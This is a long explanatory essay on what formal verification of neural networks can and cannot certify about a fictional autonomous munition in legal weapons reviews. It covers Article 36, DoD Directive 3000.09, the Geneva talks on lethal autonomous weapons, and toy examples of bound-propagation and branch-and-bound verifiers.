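# What formal verification of neural networks can certify about weapon behavior

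## What a weapons review asks and what a proof offers

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Designers of computer chips and aircraft software have relied on it for decades. More recently, researchers have extended it to neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer.

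Armed forces are now putting such networks into weapons. Before a state adopts a new weapon, its lawyers have to judge whether anyone could use it lawfully. A mathematical proof from the developer is unusually strong evidence, but it is much less obvious how far it resolves that question.

### The example munition

A fictional weapon, the example munition, makes the question concrete. It is a small armed aircraft that searches a bounded area for tracked armoured vehicles. A camera feeds images to a recognition network, which scores what is in view. A set of hand-written rules, the decision layer, uses those scores and other signals to determine whether the weapon may fire. A second network steers the aircraft. Before launch, a human sets the search area, search duration and target type, and the same person can abort the attack after launch.

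The munition flies at 50 metres per second. On each mission it meets 100 vehicles, one of which is a lawful target, so it has 99 chances to attack a vehicle it should leave alone.

### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". If the law would prohibit its use in all circumstances, the state has to give the weapon up. More often, the law would prohibit its use only in some circumstances. A weapon may be lawful in open desert and unlawful in a town, for example, and the reviewer then approves it with conditions. For the example munition, a reviewer would mostly ask where, when and against what a commander could use it while respecting distinction, proportionality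 and precautions, the three main rules on the conduct of attacks.

Article 36 leaves each state to decide who carries out the review, what evidence they need and whether outsiders may see the result. The reviewers are usually military or defence-ministry lawyers, who work from technical descriptions, test reports and the planned instructions for use. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate observes that some states that are not parties to the Protocol run effective reviews, while some parties have no review procedure. The United States is not a party but does conduct reviews.

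Reviewers may also have little time. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, instructed his department that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should finish within ten days after lawyers receive the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo would not apply to the example munition, which hunts vehicles, but ten days is a short time for a lawyer who has never read a formal proof to assess one.

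### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense sets American policy on such weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under the Department's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The example munition fits this definition, even though a human chose "tracked armoured vehicles" in advance. That choice does not make the weapon semi-autonomous, because semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets an operator has selected, and the Department does not count a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, as a selected group.

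The abort function may make the munition an operator-supervised system, a subclass whose operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. At 50 metres per second the munition covers a kilometre in 20 seconds, so it belongs in the subclass only if the radio link works and the operator is paying attention. Even then, operator-supervised systems are exempt from senior review only when they defend things such as bases, ships or deployed drones. The example munition goes out looking for targets, so three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

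Lawyers conduct a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, but cannot use that power to waive the separate instruction that the military departments conduct a legal review of any autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify.

On evidence, the Department requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, together with realistic testing both during development and under operational conditions. Verification here means checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking that it suits its purpose. The work must produce "sufficient confidence" in several things:

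- The weapon functions as anticipated in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.
- It completes engagements within the time and area that commanders intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator for more input.
- It is robust enough to minimise the probability and the consequences of failures.

Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and confirm that any AI component is robust "according to design requirements". The Department never asks for a mathematical proof, and "verification" in the directive covers ordinary engineering checks. It also gives no acceptable error rate, leaving an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. In an American review, a proof would therefore be one way among others of building confidence, with no special standing.

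The directive's wording may be about to change. As of March, the Department had last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump then gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, the memorandum dates from 5 June 2026 and puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so developers still have only the 2023 wording to work to. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the definitions and leaving the rest largely alone. That would probably change the example munition's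 paperwork more than its tests.

### What states agreed in Geneva

International talks have moved more slowly. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. They work through a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). By the end of 2025 the group had a draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), containing wording that delegates had accepted provisionally. None of it would be final until they had agreed on all of it.

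The provision of that December draft most relevant to proofs bans the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Much of this is already law. Additional Protocol I treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The draft added detail on how to comply. Under the draft, states should ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for instance by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The operator of the example munition sets the first three. States should also conduct tests, "including realistic simulations" of the weapons' use in operational environments, and legal reviews, which the draft describes in terms close to those of Article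 36.

The words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable" were added in 2026, after the December draft, and were in dispute by the last days of the final session. The positions described here come from the United Nations transcript, which is machine-made and not an official record. Mexico, Peru and Ukraine wanted the terms, and Ukraine's delegate thought that any responsible user of such a weapon must care about reliability and predictability. Australia warned that the words have separate technical meanings and suggested softening them with a qualifier such as "adequately", which Singapore also supported. The British delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and proposed folding traceability into explainability.

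A second dispute concerned simulations. The draft under discussion had dropped the word "realistic" before "simulations", and Australia and Mexico asked for it to be restored. Ukraine went further and said that a useful simulation has to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain doubted that simulations were always necessary, since a state might establish a weapon's expected performance "by other appropriate means". Mathematical proof would be an obvious candidate, though the British delegate did not mention it.

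The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told the United Nations committee preparing the next conference. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a binding treaty, reports that none of the four disputed terms survived, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It says the final version also dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and refers only to humanitarian law where earlier wording covered international law as a whole. The December draft contained all of the lost wording. Human Rights Watch also reports that the adopted text keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and affirms the need for human judgement and control. The organisation does not mention what happened to "realistic simulations", or whether the ban on effects that users cannot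 anticipate and limit kept its exact wording.

The loss of the four words matters less in law than it might seem. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the express understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations. A weapon with unforeseeable behaviour would still be unlawful under the older rules if its users could not limit its effects as those rules require. But lawyers have lost a shared international standard to which they could tie technical evidence. If states had kept a duty to show that a weapon is "adequately predictable", they would eventually have had to say what kind of demonstration was sufficient, and a proof would have been a candidate.

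At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, on 21 November, the parties gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and the conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", as its president explained (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating binding rules, at a conference of 128 parties, and the United States was among those opposed (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

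Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding instrument remained open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. Existing humanitarian law applies to the example munition and national policy sets the procedure for reviewing it, but no international text specifies what technical evidence is sufficient.

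### The form of a proof

Once training has ended, and as long as nobody lets it go on learning, a neural network is a fixed formula. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by stored constants, the weights, adds further constants, and applies a simple function to every result. The commonest such function replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with one intermediate layer looks like this:

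h = max(0, Wx + b)

y = Vh + c

Here x is the input, W and V are tables of weights, b and c are the added constants, and y is the output. In the recognition network, y is a list of scores, one for each kind of object, and in the steering network it is a flight command. Training is an automatic search for weights that give good answers on example data, and networks in use today can have millions of weights. No engineer wrote down a rule that a lawyer could read, which is a large part of why these systems trouble reviewers. But a network is still a formula, and mathematicians can prove theorems about even a very long formula.

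Every such theorem has the same form: given this model and these assumptions, this property holds for all these inputs. Written with f for the network, A for the assumptions, X for the set of inputs and P for the property, it reads:

If A holds, then P(f(x)) is true for every x in X.

The specification is the exact statement of the property and the inputs it covers. For the example munition's steering network, a developer might specify that the network commands a turn inwards whenever the aircraft is near the edge of its search area. X would then contain every combination of position, heading and speed that counts as near the edge. The assumptions would include one about how accurately the aircraft knows its own position.

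The theorem applies only to the network and conditions in its statement. If the developer retrains the network, f changes and the old theorem no longer covers it. This is one reason to welcome a clause in the December draft that would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning. If satellite navigation fails and the position error exceeds the assumed limit, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the aircraft in flight.

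X also has to match the conditions in the lawyer's approval. If a reviewer clears the munition for daylight use over open country, the proof's inputs have to include the images a camera would record under those conditions. Defining that set in terms of pixels is itself a hard problem.

A network can also meet a specification and still be useless. For example, a recognition network that labels every image "no target" would meet the specification that it never label a bus as a tank. The Department of Defense avoids the equivalent mistake in testing by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, so a weapon that never engages anything does not qualify. A useful set of specifications likewise needs at least one property that requires the weapon to act.

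### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets its specification or find an input that violates the specification. A toy example shows how a good verifier differs from a poor one.

An example steering network has one input x, the sideways distance off course, scaled to between −1 and 1, and two intermediate units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Its output, the strength of the turn, is y = h₁ + h₂. The specification is that, for any x in the range, y never exceeds 1, the most the control surfaces can deliver.

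A fast verifier might bound each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so their sum cannot exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show that y never exceeds 1, so the verifier returns "unknown". A slower verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second unit is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is zero and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover all of the infinitely many values of x, so the specification holds for every one of them.

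Both verifiers are sound, meaning that they never report a false property as proved. Only the slower one is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, a permitted input for which the property fails. If the limit were lowered to 0.999, it would return x = 1, where y is 1.

A legal reviewer needs soundness more than completeness, because an unsound verifier can issue a false certificate. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", which is not evidence that the network is either safe or unsafe, so the reviewer has to rely on tests. A complete verifier is better in principle, but the number of cases can double with every unit in the network, so in practice it may run out of time and also return "unknown".

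### Proof and testing

A tester would test the toy network by trying values of x. With the limit at 0.999, the network breaks its specification only at the two ends of the range, for about one input in a thousand. If the tester draws a thousand values at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them falls there and the network passes. For a network that takes small colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible inputs has more than 360,000 digits. Most of those pictures are noise that no camera would ever record and nobody needs to test, but testers could still try only a tiny fraction of the realistic ones.

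Test results show about how often the network fails under conditions like those in the trial. That is enough for many purposes, and for some properties of the example munition it may be all that anyone can get. But the Department requires weapons to work against adaptive adversaries, and an enemy who wants the munition to overlook a tank or strike a bus will search for an input that causes that error instead of picking inputs at random. A proof covers every input in X, so it covers the one he finds if that input belongs to X. This is the strongest reason for a weapons lawyer to care about proofs.

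A test flight can reveal faults that nobody thought of, because it uses a real lens and processor in real conditions, including mud. A proof covers only a formula and the inputs that someone chose to describe, and an enemy may use inputs outside that description.

The White House's June 2026 memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". A proof can contribute a good deal to showing reliability, since it also starts from given conditions. The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A theorem about the inputs in X cannot establish how the weapon behaves on other inputs. Verification specialists use "robustness" much more narrowly, to mean that a network's answer does not change when its input changes slightly.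 A lawyer who finds the phrase "certified robust" in a developer's file could easily assume it has the memorandum's broader meaning.

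## Writing a legal rule as a property that can be proved

Before a developer can run a verifier on the example munition, someone has to write the specification. The reviewer's questions come mostly from Additional Protocol I, whose drafters wrote for commanders. Some of these questions are easy to express mathematically. The rest depend on facts that no camera records, or on what else a commander could have done.

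### The legal tests

Distinction permits attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Since the munition hunts vehicles, its reviewer mostly needs the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2), which has two conditions. Through its nature, location, purpose or use, the object must make an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Anything that fails either condition is a civilian object. For an object o at time t:

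MilitaryObjective(o, t) = Contributes(o, t) and Advantage(o, t)

The time t matters because an object's legal status can change. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

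Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian has to treat him as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, and states disagree. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, compares their manuals. Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States accepts an honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would gain and how much harm a misidentification would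 do.

Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. That includes people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people who are defenceless because they are wounded or unconscious, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

An attack on a proper military objective can still be unlawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits it if the attacker can expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. This is the rule of proportionality. Article 57 adds precautions, under which attackers must:

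- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not otherwise protect it
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, as far as feasible
- call off the attack once they can see that the target is no military objective, or that the harm would be excessive
- warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it
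- attack the target that endangers civilians least, where several offer a similar advantage

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, military as well as humanitarian.

### From the rule to the pixels

A developer would like to prove that whenever the munition fires at an object, the object is a military objective at that moment (the arrow means "implies"):

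Fires(o, t) ⇒ MilitaryObjective(o, t)

The left side is easy enough, since firing is an event inside the weapon. But nothing on board computes military advantage. The developer has to replace the right side, in steps, with something the munition does compute:

1. Legal rule: fire only at objects that meet both conditions of Article 52(2) at the moment of the strike.
2. Target description: fire only at tracked armoured vehicles inside the search area, during the search period.
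3. Observable feature: fire only at objects that show tracks, an armoured hull and usually a gun turret from the air.
4. Pixels: fire only if the recognition network scores the current image above a set threshold for "tracked armoured vehicle".

Before launch, the commander turns the legal rule into a target description that leaves out parts of the rule. The description has no condition about military advantage, so the commander's judgement on that point is not updated while the munition searches. It also omits whose vehicle it is. Some armies use tracked armoured ambulances, which fit the description but which the law protects. Sari stresses that Article 57 also requires attackers to verify the particular object they are about to hit, and a correct judgement about its category does not do that. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object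 on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

Next, the developer replaces the vehicle's type with a description of its appearance. Excavators also have tracks, and a tank under camouflage netting may show neither tracks nor turret. How much is lost in this step depends on the target. Sari's example of a small loss is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radar emissions. Very little is lost because the emission it detects is what puts an air-defence radar in the target category. A weapon that recognises vehicles from learned visual features relies on proxies, and its reliability depends on "how well the proxy tracks the legal predicate".

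The loss between feature and pixels is harder to inspect. The network learned from labelled pictures, and if most of the tanks in those pictures stood in churned mud, it may have learned to detect mud instead of tanks. Joshua Hughes, writing as a doctoral researcher in law at Lancaster University, warns that deep-learning systems cannot comprehend context and can appear to work as intended when they do not. There is also no formula that picks out all images of tanks, which is why a network is needed. A proof can therefore cover only a set of images that someone can define, and an engineer has to argue separately that this set resembles what the camera will record.

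A developer who proves a statement about pixels has therefore proved only the last item on the list. To connect that proof to the legal rule, the reviewer needs evidence for each replacement, and most of that evidence will not be mathematical.

### Four vehicles

Better training can reduce some of these losses, but others would remain even with a perfect network. Let g(s) be the image the camera records in situation s. Suppose that two situations give the same image, g(s₁) = g(s₂), and that the vehicle is a lawful target only in s₁. The network receives the same input in both situations, so it gives the same answer, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Extra sensors or a longer look may distinguish some such pairs. Where they do not, no verifier can prove the legal property, because every possible network violates it.

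An abandoned tank is the clearest case. The ICRC points out that if destroying an object no longer offers a definite military advantage, the object is not a military objective and attacking it is unlawful. That may well be true of a wreck the enemy left behind months ago. But if a recovery crew could tow the same tank away tonight and repair it, destroying it probably does offer an advantage. The difference depends on whether the enemy plans to recover the tank and is able to repair it. A thermal camera would show that the engine is cold, but the engine of a tank waiting in ambush may be cold too.

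If a tank's crew is surrendering, the tank may remain a military objective, but the munition cannot destroy it without killing people whom Article 41 protects. The law prescribes no single signal for surrender. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium, among others, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier raising his hands may also look much like one about to shoulder a weapon to a sensor. A developer could substitute a more cautious rule, "do not fire while a person is visible on or beside the vehicle". This property is clear, but it depends on a second recognition task, and a crew that learned of it could protect a fighting tank by leaving one man outside. If the crew raise their hands when the aircraft is 200 metres away, it also has only four seconds to respond before it reaches them.

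A truck carrying ammunition to the front is a military objective, but the example munition ignores it because the truck has no tracks or armour. This breaks no rule, since the law does not oblige anyone to attack a lawful target. A weapon's target description can be much narrower than the law allows, and a narrower one is usually easier to defend. Adding trucks to the target list would endanger civilians. A truck carrying shells under a tarpaulin looks the same as one carrying flour, and the ICRC warns that a weapon searching for utility trucks used by soldiers is highly likely to strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

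A recognition network can correctly identify a tank beside a school, and the attack can still be unlawful. Whether the harm would be excessive depends on how many children are inside, how far the blast reaches and how much destroying the tank matters that day. Sari describes three ways of handling such cases: the weapon sends its sensor data to a human who makes the assessment, makes the assessment itself, or breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Breaking off is the easiest to specify. A developer could require that the munition never fire within a stated distance of any protected site on its map. As Sari says, breaking off makes the weapon less useful militarily, and this requirement also depends on an accurate map. If the pupils moved to a farmhouse last week and the map doesn't show it, the proof still holds, but it doesn't rule out firing near the farmhouse.

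### Which properties translate

The candidate properties differ mainly in whether every term refers to something the weapon measures.

| Property | A specification for the example munition | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | Fire only if the target's estimated position is inside the area by more than the largest position error | Whether the error can exceed that limit, for instance under jamming |
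| Search time | Never fire after the time limit | Whether the clock is right |
| Altitude | Never fire outside a stated height band | Altimeter errors |
| Abort | Never fire after receiving an abort | Whether the signal arrives |
| Vehicle type | The label stays the same for every image in a stated set | Whether the label was correct, and whether real images fall in the set |
| Doubt | Never fire when the score is below the threshold | Whether a higher score means little doubt |
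| Excessive harm | None, though a casualty limit can stand in for it | Whether that limit suits this attack |
| Feasible precautions | None | What else the commander could have done |

Limits on area, time and altitude, and requirements to abort, translate well into provable properties. For the search area, let q be the target's true position, q̂ the munition's estimate, and e the largest possible error in metres. If q̂ lies inside the area and more than e metres from its edge, then q lies inside too. This property fully captures the area limit as long as the assumption about e holds, which engineers can test. None of these limits is itself a rule of targeting law, but they matter to lawyers because a commander who knows where and for how long a weapon can strike has a manageable number of possible attacks to assess in advance. The ICRC wants treaty limits on duration, area and number of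 engagements for this purpose, and also wants a human to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off.

A requirement to recognise a vehicle type can only partly be written as a provable property. A verifier can prove that the network gives the same answer across a set of images, but that answer can be wrong.

Part of the rule on doubt can also be written as a property, though lawyers disagree about how much. Sari argues that a weapon applies the presumption properly by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level, if a reasonable commander would accept that level. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes a stricter view held by most or all of the legal experts at a workshop. They accepted that programmers might encode "doubt", but only as a fail-safe on top of a human's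 evaluation.

Even on Sari's view, a network's score is not the probability that the target is lawful. Suppose the network always recognises the one lawful target and mistakes each of the other 99 vehicles for a target one time in 100. On an average mission it flags the lawful target and about one wrong vehicle, so a flag is right only about half the time, which just about meets the Norwegian standard. If a lawyer read "reasonable certainty" as 95 per cent, the network could mistake no more than about one in 1,900 of the other vehicles for a target. A developer can prove that the munition never fires when the score is below its threshold, but the proof does not supply either of these error rates.

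The rule against excessive civilian harm does not translate into a provable property, because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage without giving a common scale. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how language models choose targets, sets its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm using the "non-combatant casualty value", a figure from US military practice. A developer could prove that a weapon's own casualty estimate never exceeds such a figure when it fires. But a limit that seems tolerable for an attack on an enemy headquarters would be indefensible for an attack on a wreck, and the limit cannot change with the military advantage unless someone also puts a number on that advantage. Bruun and colleagues report the same worry from their workshop, that whoever sets such indicators must be willing to express the value of different things numerically.

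The duty to take feasible precautions can't be written as a provable property of the munition for another reason. Article 57 requires comparing the attack with its alternatives, such as one more reconnaissance flight or a different weapon. If a commander could have reduced civilian harm by using a weapon that let a human intervene before the strike, the ICRC thinks the commander may have had to choose it. The example munition's specification doesn't include the commander's other weapons.

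### Different standards

Lawyers judge an attacker by what he knew and what he could feasibly have done. Sari recounts that delegates at the diplomatic conference that wrote the Protocol considered a duty to "ensure" that targets were military objectives. The British delegate objected that this would be an unrealistic, absolute obligation, and the conference settled on feasibility. The duty to verify is therefore one of conduct, and a commander who took every feasible step and still hit the wrong object has not breached it. A theorem, by contrast, is false if it fails for even one input in the set X, regardless of whether everyone acted reasonably.

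A failed proof does not make a weapon unlawful. If the verifier returns "unknown", the property may or may not hold. A counterexample is more serious, but how serious depends on the image. A pattern of coloured noise that the network scores as a tank matters little unless an enemy can paint it on something. A bus that the network scores as a tank when the sun is low matters more, because that failure could realistically occur in use. Once the developer has found it, low sun is a foreseeable danger, and in the ICRC's view anyone who uses an autonomous weapon must understand its risk of error, including error that an enemy induces. The reviewer would probably restrict the munition to certain hours or send it back, and a commander who ignored the restriction could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution. Verification can therefore increase an attacker's legal burden by revealing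 how the weapon fails.

A successful proof also does not make an attack lawful. It may cover the wrong property, as with the abandoned tank, or the wrong conditions. It also cannot fulfill duties that continue after launch, such as calling off an attack when something changes. But it can support a commander's claim that he had good reason to rely on the weapon, and a conduct-based rule allows this kind of evidence.

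The ICRC's reading of the law resembles a theorem in one respect, because it covers every member of a set. It holds that users must be sure, at launch, that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful over the whole area and period of operation. But the ICRC limits the set to reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances, for which engineers have no formula.

### Can anyone encode the law of targeting?

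Roboticists and lawyers argued about this long before verifiers could handle networks of useful size. In his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin argued for encoding the rules in an "ethical governor", a component that checks each proposed use of force against constraints from the laws of war and blocks whatever breaks them. He thought that a machine could eventually comply better than human soldiers, though not perfectly, because soldiers shoot out of fear, anger or self-preservation, while a robot need not fire first to protect itself. In *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), Musandu objected that the governor is only a "bottleneck" on lethal impulses the robot has already generated, and wanted complete verification before any such action begins.

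A list of prohibitions over true-or-false facts is nearly ideal for a verifier, so Arkin's approach is strongest where the facts come from a clock or a map. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, questioned whether robots could establish other facts, such as who is a civilian. He argued that robots lack sensors good enough to tell civilians from combatants and the common sense to read a battlefield. He also argued that programmers lack a definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, since the Protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, which weakens the complaint about sensors but does not supply the missing definition.

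Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. If he is right, a machine could give the correct answer every time and still not do what the law requires, so no theorem about its answers could show that it complies.

Governments disagree along similar lines. Bruun and colleagues list the standards that experts at their workshop thought too dependent on context for technical indicators, including direct participation in hostilities, "doubt", "excessive" and "definite military advantage". Britain and the United States see nothing in the rules that prevents heavy reliance on autonomous functions, as long as decisions reflect human agency and humans remain accountable. Some participants regarded the present limits as technical rather than legal, and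 Bruun and colleagues ask states to clarify which kind of limit they mean. The distinction matters for verification because better proofs can change only technical limits.

Sari (2026) divides the duty of target verification into four components: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the other steps concerned. With the example munition, the commander characterises the target in law before launch, by deciding that enemy tracked armoured vehicles are military objectives. The camera and the recognition network then gather information, compare it with a threshold and select a particular vehicle. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty at launch, because it concerns a particular vehicle and none has been selected yet.

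Sari's position conflicts with that of the ICRC, which holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to machine processes. Sari replies that this view, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which a few scholars accept but the ICRC does not. He says Article 57 does not reserve verification for people. But if humans could feasibly verify targets with more confidence than the machine, the duty to verify would require them to take part, other things being equal.

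Sari's reading is persuasive, particularly on the point that the duty concerns individual objects. The ICRC can still answer that a commander who tightly limits area, time and target type has made the relevant judgement for every strike he could foresee. But accepting Sari's view makes the developer's evidence harder to produce, because it allows the recognition network to perform part of a legal duty. Compliance then depends on whether the network performs that part well enough, and the network is also the component whose legally relevant property is hardest to write down.

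### Limiting targets to military objectives by nature

The ICRC wants a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, armoured personnel carriers, warships and military radars. This would make the legal rule easier to write as a specification. These objects contribute to military action more or less all the time, so a judgement made at launch is likely to hold until the strike. They also resemble civilian objects less. For example, a weapon that listens for a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. The ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026), published for the last Geneva session, lists provisions it wanted added to the draft, including this restriction and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

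The example munition would already comply, because tanks are on the ICRC's list. The abandoned tank and the surrendering crew would remain as difficult as before, since an object's nature determines only whether it contributes to military action. The problem of the school would mostly no longer arise, but only because the ICRC also proposes confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

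That second restriction would limit the munition much more. On each mission it meets 99 vehicles it should leave alone, and if even a few of them are civilian, the commander could not launch it there at all. The ICRC believes existing law already imposes part of this restriction. In its view, launching a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack when the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. Whether the user should expect that depends on how often the network mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank.

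## Running a verifier and judging whether it can finish

Once the developer has written a specification the verifier can read, the remaining work is computation. The steering network's turn-inwards property covers infinitely many flight states, so the verifier has to work with whole ranges of inputs at once.

### Pushing bounds through the layers

Most verifiers first search quickly for a counterexample, since finding one disproves the property. If the search fails, they try to prove the property. The simplest method is to calculate upper and lower bounds on every number inside the network.

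Take a tiny network that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5

where ReLU(x) is the usual name for max(0, x). The developer wants to prove that y is positive for every x from 0 to 1. The two ReLU terms cancel, so y is always 0.5. A verifier that uses intervals computes the range of each term separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and y lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. That is true but proves nothing, because the range includes negative numbers. Interval arithmetic has discarded the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

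Linear relaxation keeps that fact. Instead of a lowest and a highest number, the verifier stores straight-line formulas in x that lie below and above each unit's output. Let z be the input to a ReLU unit and suppose the earlier layers show that z lies between l and u. There are three cases:

- If l is at least 0, the unit is always on, and its output is exactly z.
- If u is at most 0, the unit is always off, and its output is 0.
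- Otherwise the unit is undecided. Its output h then satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the tiny network both units are always on, so the verifier gets y = x − x + 0.5 = 0.5, which finishes the proof. Undecided units reduce precision, but not always by much. The toy steering network from the first section computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and intervals could only show that its output is at most 2. The upper lines for its two units are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, so the output is at most 1, the limit the developer wanted.

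### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part. In the tiny network, plain intervals can prove that y is positive if the range of x is cut into four equal pieces. On each piece the two ReLU terms can differ by at most 0.25, so y lies in [0.25, 0.75]. Two pieces give only [0, 1], which leaves open the possibility that y is zero.

The full procedure is a loop:

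1. Bound the output over the whole input set. If the bounds meet the specification, this part is done.
2. If they do not, run the network on a promising input from the set. If that input breaks the specification, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise split the set in two and go back to step 1 for each half.

The verifier has proved the property when no parts remain. Because the parts together cover the whole input set, nothing has escaped.

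Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs. With five inputs and four pieces each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 boxes to check. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the same split would give 4³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 1,850 digits. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on the undecided units instead, treating each as on in one branch and off in the other.

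A second toy example shows why this helps. Let y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, and suppose the developer needs y never to exceed 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. The tightest upper bound from linear relaxation is 0.75, because the upper line for the first unit is well above its real output at that point. Splitting on the first unit gives two branches. If the unit is off, y is at most 0. If it is on, its output is exactly x, and the lower lines for the second unit keep y at or below 0.5, so both branches meet the limit.

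Each split can double the number of branches, so 40 undecided units could require about a trillion. At a million branches a second, that would take 13 days, and 50 units would take 36 years. But a good verifier can usually discard a branch after a few splits, long before it has decided every unit.

### Why some networks will always be hard

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This puts it in a large family of problems, many of them from scheduling and logic, that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all, and most mathematicians think no such method exists.

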